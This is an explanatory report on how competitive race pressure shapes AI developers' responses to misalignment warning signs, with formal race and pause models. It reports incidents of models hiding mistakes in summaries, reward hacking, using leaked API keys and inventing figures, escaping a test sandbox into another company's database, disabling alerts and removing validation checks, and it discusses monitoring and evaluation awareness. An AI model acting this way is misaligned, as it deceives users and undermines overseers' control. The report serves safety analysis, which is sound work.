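# Race pressure and how AI developers respond to warning signs of misalignment

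## Warning signs of misalignment and what a developer can do about them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, regularly find a model doing things that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a test or hiding a mistake from the user. The company then has to choose between a quick fix and a slower response, such as stopping work to find out what went wrong. Many people who work on AI safety worry that competition pushes companies towards the quick fix. The incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead is usually called race pressure. Watchdogs have urged the industry for years to slow down for the sake of safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and those calls grew in 2026 after OpenAI's models broke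 into another company's systems during a test. By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

### Misalignment and its warning signs

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. Alignment is the work of preventing that. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its internals, so developers rely on warning signs, which are behaviours that suggest misalignment.

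A warning sign does not prove that a model is misaligned. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for how companies should report on the models they use in-house, recommends a low threshold so that reports include possible signs as well as confirmed cases. Some of the possible signs will turn out to have ordinary explanations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) that switched off security alerts because the user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and it took the instruction to cover the alerts as well.

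Four kinds of warning sign matter most here. Several examples below come from incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

Deception means that a model misleads people about what it did, knows or intends. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, several copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into their working summaries during training to hide mistakes from the user. A model uses these summaries to resume a long task.

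Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success without achieving what the task was for. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards behaviour that earns reward. If the scoring has a loophole, training can teach the model to use it. Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 case in which OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data in its answers. The model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and then tried to cite that file.

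Power-seeking means that a model acquires access, resources or influence beyond what its task needs. One OpenAI model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public code repositories for API keys (codes that let a program use an online service) that their owners had left exposed, and it used one without permission. This is a mild case, since the key was a means of answering the question. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that the model tried to use disposable email accounts and, when it still could not get the figures, invented them. The episode therefore also involved deception.

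The last kind is acting outside authorised scope, where a model does something its instructions or permissions did not cover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents found information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. The information was already public and the agents did no obvious damage. The episode is still a warning sign because the agents might overstep again with something that matters more.

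*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study of whether training data can predict misbehaviour, also lists sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability, especially in tests). None of these examples gives a rate, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's caution that its reports describe individual instances and do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

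### Where in development a sign appears, and what stopping costs there

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Other companies define the stages slightly differently, but all have recognisable stages of training, use by the developer's own staff and public release.

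Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data, and continues with RL. Late in training, the model runs code and uses tools, so it can already misbehave in ways that affect the outside world. The UK government's AI Security Institute observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. Stopping training at this stage leaves expensive computers idle or on other work and delays everything that depends on the new model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". How much a delay matters depends on how close the rivals are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay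 to pretraining "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News.

In internal deployment, a developer's own employees use a model for real work, often with access to code and company systems, before or without a public release. Two of OpenAI's July 2026 incidents involved such unreleased models. In one, models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. In the other, a model posted its benchmark results publicly although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both incidents and reports that internal models increasingly shape the development of their successors, and that Claude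 writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. The article raises this as a danger because a model could sabotage the code that researchers rely on. This reliance also makes it harder to stop using a model, because a developer that takes its best internal model offline probably slows its own research while its rivals' models keep working.

The costs of holding a model back are easier to see at public release. The company forgoes revenue and may lose customers to a competitor. If the model is already on sale, withdrawing it also breaks products that customers have built on it. But the company may not lose its whole investment in training. When OpenAI decided not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to put the same base model through further RL and make later models from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

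Outsiders see warning signs most clearly around a launch, because a company can find one during training, deal with it in an afternoon and tell no one. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of signs found that late.

### The possible responses

A developer that has noticed a sign has roughly six things it can do:

- Patch the behaviour. This is a quick change that stops what people can see, such as a new instruction to the model or a filter on its output, without establishing the cause. For the agent that switched off security alerts, one extra line saying that alerts are not messages might do.
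- Train it away, with further training that penalises the sign or rewards its absence. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for penalising models that exploit their training environments, according to Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The worry, which researchers have tested in experiments, is that a model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.
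- Disclose it and release the model anyway. Developers usually do this in the system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests and known problems. OpenAI's reporting framework separates disclosure from repair: the company says it will publish some incidents within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12, even if it has not yet fixed the behaviour.
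- Restrict access. The developer can limit who may use the model, or limit what the model can reach. OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no live internet connection.
- Delay the release while it does more training or testing.
- Pause and investigate, which means stopping training, internal use or release for a time because of a safety concern, and using that time to look for the cause.

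Developers often combine these responses, and pauses vary widely in length. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Such a pause may last an hour, while the halts to training later in 2026 lasted days or weeks.

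The first three responses can be reasonable. A patch is the right answer to a misunderstanding about Slack messages, and OpenAI regards training against reward hacking as a first line of defence. These responses cause trouble when a developer uses them on a problem that it has not understood. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a company that uses each incident to find the underlying problem may succeed, while one that patches each incident in turn is sitting on "a time bomb".

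### What an investigation adds

Investigators first try to establish why the behaviour happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes into system factors (how the developer built and trained the agent), contextual factors (the instructions and tools it had on that occasion) and cognitive errors (mistakes in how the agent understood or reasoned about the situation). Incidents that look alike can have different causes. If an agent disabled an alert because it misread an instruction, it needs a clearer instruction. If it did so because training had rewarded it for removing whatever slowed it down, the same habit would turn up elsewhere, and a clearer instruction would cover only one case. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence that bad habits spread in this way, reporting that models trained to reward hack also showed some misaligned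 behaviour of other kinds, such as deception about their use of tools.

To tell the causes apart, investigators need the agent's logs, the record of its tool use and any chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them afterwards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the OpenAI document underlying the guidelines, has a section on investigating misalignment incidents.

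Developers can also measure how widespread the behaviour is. In one of its September reports, OpenAI identified 27 summaries into which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions. Counting cases this way is slow when the behaviour is rare, and it relies on monitors that can miss some. To compare models on equal terms, OpenAI also has them continue the same real conversations from the same point, with simulated tool responses.

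The hardest part is finding out whether a fix works outside the tests. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its good behaviour may then reveal little about what it will do in ordinary use. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, a result it called somewhat surprising. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, but a better score after a fix is weaker evidence than it may seem. One remedy is to let other AI agents search for failures by repeatedly changing the task and watching how the model reacts. With this method, OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress.

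Investigating warning signs takes time. In November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to examine four claims inside OpenAI: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports a team of six working for four months. That is much broader than tracing one incident, but OpenAI had been planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. A thorough investigation can easily outlast the gap between two models, and that is where one would expect race pressure to have its effect.

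### The causal question

Suppose a developer finds, two weeks before a launch, that its model hides mistakes in its summaries. It adds a filter and launches on time, while a rival is also about to launch. The race caused this quick fix only if the developer would have responded differently to the same warning sign with no rival close behind. If it would have added the filter and launched anyway, competition doesn't explain its response, even if the competition was real.

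There are at least four other explanations. The developer may have missed the sign or noticed it late. Before August 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of its runs in which models used tools. The people in charge may have seen the sign and thought it minor, which could be reasonable for a single odd summary. They may have believed the fix was adequate because it passed the tests they had. Or the company may have wanted the money. A firm with no competitors would still lose revenue by waiting and would still have investors to answer to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune he would be willing to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest", according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. That conflict would exist without Anthropic or Google. Investors' interests may not always favour speed,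 though. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, but one day's price is weak evidence.

These explanations are hard to separate from race pressure, because race pressure can work through them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that it monitors. A company that cut back on monitoring to keep up with a rival, and so missed a warning sign, would honestly report that it had not seen the problem, even though competition was part of the cause. OpenAI also says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), so a developer may be reacting to a race that is less close than it believes.

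Competition can also encourage safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that companies also compete to look responsible. He reports that recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice told the companies they had turned down, which then took more interest in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible. If a company pauses, an observer can therefore conclude only that something outweighed race pressure, not that the pressure was absent. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. She also reports that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so the delay is evidence of the company's willingness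 to accept that disadvantage, but weak evidence of how it responds to a warning sign.

Researchers can't rerun a real decision without the competitors, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence. Formal models show what a company that cares about both safety and winning would choose, and under which assumptions competition makes it less careful, but real companies may not meet those assumptions. Experiments with people or AI models as players come closest to the missing comparison, because the experimenter can vary the competition and hold the rest fixed, but the stakes are small and the players are not companies. Developers' written safety policies are useful because the companies wrote them before the event. Some contain competitor-contingent clauses, which make a safety duty depend on what rivals do. Such a clause is direct evidence that a company expects competition to affect its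 conduct, though the company may never invoke it. Case reports of releases and pauses give the sequence of warning signs and responses, with dates, but usually include too little about the reasons. Employees and executives can explain the reasons, and only they know what was said in internal discussions, but their reputations, shares and grievances may bias their accounts.

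## Models of how much safety racing firms choose

In a formal model of a race, each firm has a set of choices and a value for every outcome, and it chooses on the assumption that its rivals are reasoning the same way. Outsiders can observe some of the features that drive the results, such as the number of rivals and how close together they are in the race.

### The race to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The rules of their model are:

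- There are n teams, each trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), every value being equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
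- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team gains little by dropping its precautions when μ is large, because teams then differ widely in ability. When μ is small, the outcome of the race depends largely on how much risk each team is willing to take.

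Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

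Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that its strongest rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ. The cost falls on the cases in which the team would have won anyway. These have probability 1/n, and in them a disaster is now more likely by ε, which makes the expected loss ε/n. No team wants to move when gain and loss are equal:

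es/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne).

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, teams choose s = 1 whenever μ/(ne) is 1 or more, because safety cannot exceed 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. In this model, extra rivals increase the danger because a team gains the same amount from reducing safety however many teams there are, but a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it seldom faces the risk it has added.

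### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability x, but not the other teams'. Each team chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.

If every team has full information, only the gap between the best two teams matters. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team would need a safety level of s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is larger, because any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake.

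The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas.

| Teams, enmity and μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which was the paper's surprising result. Public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge at full enmity, but it can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team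 seldom beats four others.

Developers now usually publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, so the current competition is closer to the last column than to the first. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, then Δ is small and the leader has little room for caution under the formula.

That conclusion depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in a preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, call this an extreme assumption, since even a tiny lead decides the race. In their two-team version, a lead only raises the chance of winning, and they call a race "decisive" when small leads raise it a lot. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is often safer, since teams that discover they are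 far apart compete less hard. They also let the loser's carelessness contribute to disaster, which increases the danger for most plausible parameter values because laggards take more risks than leaders and each team relies on the other's precautions.

### Sharing the prize

Since enmity drives the result, a policy that makes losing less painful should make firms more careful. One proposal, by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, is the windfall clause, a promise that a firm makes in advance to give a large share of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to the Armstrong model. The winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize, and firms regard the donated money with a "donation enmity" d, which is 0 if they value it as much as a success of their own. Firms then behave as if their enmity were

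e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the two teams in the earlier example (μ = 1, e = 1) pledge half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.4, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and their safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each firm's expected payoff also rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even after the donation. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining such a pledge when the competition is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to back out after learning each other's capabilities.

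A firm that signs the pledge alone gives up profits while its rivals share the benefit, so Bova and colleagues have it take effect only once every competitor has signed. A firm that wins such a large prize may also become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

### A race in many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study players who copy whatever seems to work, whereas Armstrong's teams reason their way to an equilibrium. Two players race through W rounds of development towards a final prize B, and in every round they divide a smaller benefit b according to their speeds. A safe player bears a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids this cost and moves at speed v, which is greater than 1, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of that setback is r for a player who is always unsafe and half of r for one who is unsafe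 half the time. Unsafe play also has some chance of being discovered in each round, and a player who is discovered earns nothing for that round.

Some players always play safe and some always play unsafe. The rest start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. In a simulated population of 100, players tend to adopt the strategies of others who have earned more. Han and colleagues calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

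If the race is short, the final prize swamps everything else and the conditions become simple. Two safe players share the prize, which gives each B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe players also share it but finish v times sooner, so each gets v × B/(2W), multiplied by 1 − r to allow for setbacks. Everyone is therefore better off if all play safe, provided that

r > 1 − 1/v.

Whether safe play spreads is another matter. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and the safe one gets nothing. Averaging over both kinds of opponent, safe play does better only when

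r > 1 − 1/(3v).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though every player would prefer that everyone play safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. At a risk of 0.6, for example, an all-unsafe population earns 60% of what an all-safe one would. The zone widens with more than two players, because a single unsafe player is enough to beat the safe ones. Below 0.33, unsafe play also spreads, but it leaves the players better off.

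In a short race, being caught playing unsafely hardly matters, because a player loses only one round's earnings and keeps its progress towards the prize. In a long race, where the earnings along the way count for more than the prize, safe play becomes common once either detection or setbacks are likely enough. Players in a long race can even be more careful than is best for their average payoff. A regulator should be wary of the recommendation to encourage risk-taking in that case, because "social welfare" in this model means the players' average payoff and leaves out harm to the public. Other researchers have since had people and language models play similar games.

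### When firms would cooperate on safety

The dilemma zone is an example of a collective action problem, where everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out when a firm would cooperate anyway. Cooperating here means continuing to invest an acceptable amount in safety, and firms that do so can still compete on everything else.

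Write a for a firm's payoff when both firms cooperate, b when it cooperates and the other does not, c when it exploits the other's cooperation, and d when neither cooperates. If the firm thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive when trust (p) or the shared gains (a) rise, when the loss from being let down shrinks (a higher b), when the profit from exploiting others (c) falls, or when a general race to the bottom gets worse for everyone (a lower d).

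Suppose a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4. The firm cooperates if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If b, the payoff from cooperating when the other firm does not, were 2, a probability above one half would be enough. But if c, the payoff from exploiting a careful rival, rose to 12, the firm would do better not to cooperate in a single encounter, however likely the other was to cooperate. Askell and colleagues expect close competition among leading firms to push them away from cooperation, since a small cut in safety can then win the lead.

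They think their one-shot model is probably too pessimistic, because real firms meet repeatedly and can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating. They also acknowledge that being first may be worth less than people assume, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They think the most plausible reason that other industries where speed is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals, mostly avoid a race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Self-regulation has a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

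### Does it matter how many firms there are?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the newest prominent paper on how the number of competitors affects safety. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe from AGI rises.

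They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms keep racing although they expect AGI to be bad for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Racing is therefore compatible with a company's public alarm about AI and its support for regulation that would bind everyone.

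Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting computing power could increase the risk.

The models agree less about what one firm's restraint achieves. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), safety effort is fixed and firms choose only their speed. In that model, rivals only partly match one firm's slowdown, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all firms.

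Competition does not always reduce safety in these models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a developer that sells access to its AI model to other businesses, which bear costs when the model is unsafe and so will pay more for a safe one. Competition among those businesses generally raises the developer's investment in safety. This doesn't contradict the race models, which concern competition between developers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry can lead firms to release too early when being first is valuable, but can also lead them to delay when each waits to learn from the others' experience.

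### When a warning sign arrives midway

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, knowing exactly how much risk it carries. In Han's model, players act in every round, but they respond to one another's success, not to new information about the danger. Neither model covers a developer that finds its AI hiding mistakes and so learns, after choosing how hard to race, that its safety level is lower than it thought.

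The assumptions Armstrong and colleagues make can also be applied to a case they do not consider, in which a team discovers a safety flaw during the race. Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, each of which has chosen a safety level of 0.5. One discovers a flaw that puts its real level at 0.3, while its rival does not learn of the flaw and continues as before. If the first team slows down by x to restore safety, its chance of winning becomes (1 − x)²/2, and its expected payoff is (0.3 + x)(1 − x)²/2. This is largest when x is about 0.13. The team therefore repairs two-thirds of the flaw, which raises its safety level to 0.43 and lowers its chance of winning from 50% to about 38%. With no rival, it would lose nothing by slowing down, so it would repair the flaw completely.

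So even at maximum enmity, a firm that understands the news slows down, but competition makes its response incomplete, roughly like a patch before a launch. The firm's judgement matters as much. If it underestimated the flaw at 0.05, it would repair only 0.03 of the real 0.2, leaving far more of the problem in place than competition alone did. Someone who saw only a small fix could not tell whether competition or misjudgement was the cause.

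In Han's game, news can have no effect for another reason. With a speed advantage of 1.5, suppose the players' best estimate of the setback risk rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Both values are in the dilemma zone, so unsafe play still spreads, even though there is now a stronger case for everyone to be careful. The players would change their behavior only if news raised the estimate above 0.78. If real firms behaved this way, they might show no visible response to a series of moderate warning signs, then change after one severe incident.

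In Askell and colleagues' terms, a developer's reaction to a warning sign also depends on whether it expects rivals to stop for a similar one. A rival can patch a model without telling anyone, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. They add that a company might unintentionally underinvest in safety because it failed to foresee the consequences.

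These models put safety on a single scale, so they can't distinguish a patch from retraining or a pause, and none of them includes a fix that looks good in tests but fails in use. In Armstrong's version only the winner can cause harm, but the AI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was one that OpenAI had not released. Armstrong's version also assumes that any disaster is total, while most warning signs are small and embarrass a company or lose it a customer. Nobody has measured e, μ or r for a real company, so figures such as "two-thirds of the flaw" illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size.

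The models also leave out what happens after a firm makes its choice. If a firm slows down, its rival may slow too or speed up to take advantage, and the firm might decide differently if it could stop for a month and then resume. Some newer models allow for this, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms choose their speed at every moment and can pause.

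## Models of when rival firms slow down or stop

Suppose two firms are racing and both see their newest models hide mistakes from users, a warning sign of misalignment. Each firm can pause to fix the problem or carry on. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause or both carry on. If only one pauses, its chance falls to 30% and its rival's rises to 70%. A model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if its developer carried on and a 1% chance if its developer paused. A firm's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its model causes no disaster.

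| | Firm B pauses | Firm B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pauses | A 0.495, B 0.495 | A 0.297, B 0.63 |
| Firm A carries on | A 0.63, B 0.297 | A 0.45, B 0.45 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.63 by carrying on and 0.495 by pausing. If B carries on, A gets 0.45 by carrying on and 0.297 by pausing. A therefore does better by carrying on whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both carry on and get 0.45 each, although each would get 0.495 if both paused.

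A firm would gain from pausing alone if the pause reduced its chance of winning only slightly. If q is the lone pauser's chance of winning, pausing is better when 0.99q > 0.45, so q must be above about 0.455. The firm would therefore accept a loss of up to about 4.5 percentage points, but in the example it loses 20. If the loss grows in proportion to the length of the pause, the firm would accept a pause about a quarter as long, provided that the shorter pause fixed the problem equally well.

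A more serious warning also changes the choice. Suppose a pause still sets a firm back 20 points and still cuts the risk to 1%, but the risk without a pause is higher than 10%. Once that risk passes 29%, a firm prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above 41%, it prefers to pause even if its rival doesn't. Between 29% and 41%, each firm wants to do whatever the other does, so they will both pause if they trust each other and both carry on if they don't.

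*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, finds the same pair of thresholds in a game between two states deciding whether to stop developing superintelligence. The game varies how bad a disaster would be, while the example above varies how likely it is. When one state is ahead, the two thresholds differ between the states, so the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The same asymmetry could arise between a leading AI company and a smaller rival.

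### When stopping is final

In these games each side decides once, without seeing what the other does, but real firms can watch each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, after which they cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is and never falls as that firm advances. Developing new technology creates the hazard and using existing technology does not, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

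A firm should keep advancing while the proportional growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.8 per unit of progress when the two firms are level, with 0.3 coming from a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each unit of progress, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units.

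If firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond that point. A firm at that point would want to stop if it were alone in the race, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Both prefer that to continuing. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. In the example this is about 1.9 units, so rivalry can carry the technology almost twice as far.

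Higher hazards lower both limits. The model doesn't include news that arrives midway, but if a warning sign made both firms raise their estimate of the starting hazard from 0.2 to 0.3, the upper limit would fall from about 3.5 units to 2.5. Two firms already at 3 would then stop immediately.

### Slow news and distrust

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first then loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If firms learn of stops slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, but equilibria in which both stop still exist.

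How slowly news must travel for endless racing to be an equilibrium depends on the danger. The paper works through a very dangerous case, in which disaster would strike after one period on average if the firms kept going. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 periods of current profit, while stopping together is worth 10. Because the difference is so large, endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. With shorter delays, both firms may race a little past the point where they should have stopped, because each would rather stop second. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

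Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever happens. In the same dangerous case, with an average delay of two periods, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If each firm thinks the other is less than 9% likely to be willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together or race forever.
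- Above 17%, the chance that two willing firms race forever has an upper bound, which falls as trust rises. At 50% trust it is about 4%.

Firms need so little trust here because racing is almost worthless to them. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, racing is more attractive, and every equilibrium ends in disaster unless trust is at least 38%. A warning sign that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard would therefore reduce the trust they need to stop.

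Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also keep firms from stopping, because a firm loses less by racing until it has proof. At a trust level of about 8%, two firms can stop together if the news takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, both prefer to wait for proof, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first loses little before its rival follows.

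All of these results assume that the danger ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the alternative, in which existing systems remain dangerous after both firms have stopped. The decision to stop then depends on how much further progress adds to the danger. Suppose that profit grows at a rate of 0.4, the discount rate is 0.1 and each unit of progress adds 0.1 to the hazard. The firm stops if the profit growth rate is below the added hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. At a current hazard of 0.1, this ratio is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, so the firm stops. At a current hazard of 0.4, the ratio is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, so the firm continues, because it has less to lose from the extra risk. A warning sign that existing models are dangerous could thus prolong a race.

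### Pausing while safety catches up

Most real pauses are temporary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the same two economists, allows for this by letting a firm's speed take any value from 0 to 1 at any time. It also adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle at a given time. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than a racing firm's speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the distance above the threshold and that continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

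A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's, with α greater than β. Two firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing together at speed g along the threshold. The outcome depends on where the hazard of racing lies relative to two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. By racing together the firms gain (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, which is more than the hazard costs them.
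- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
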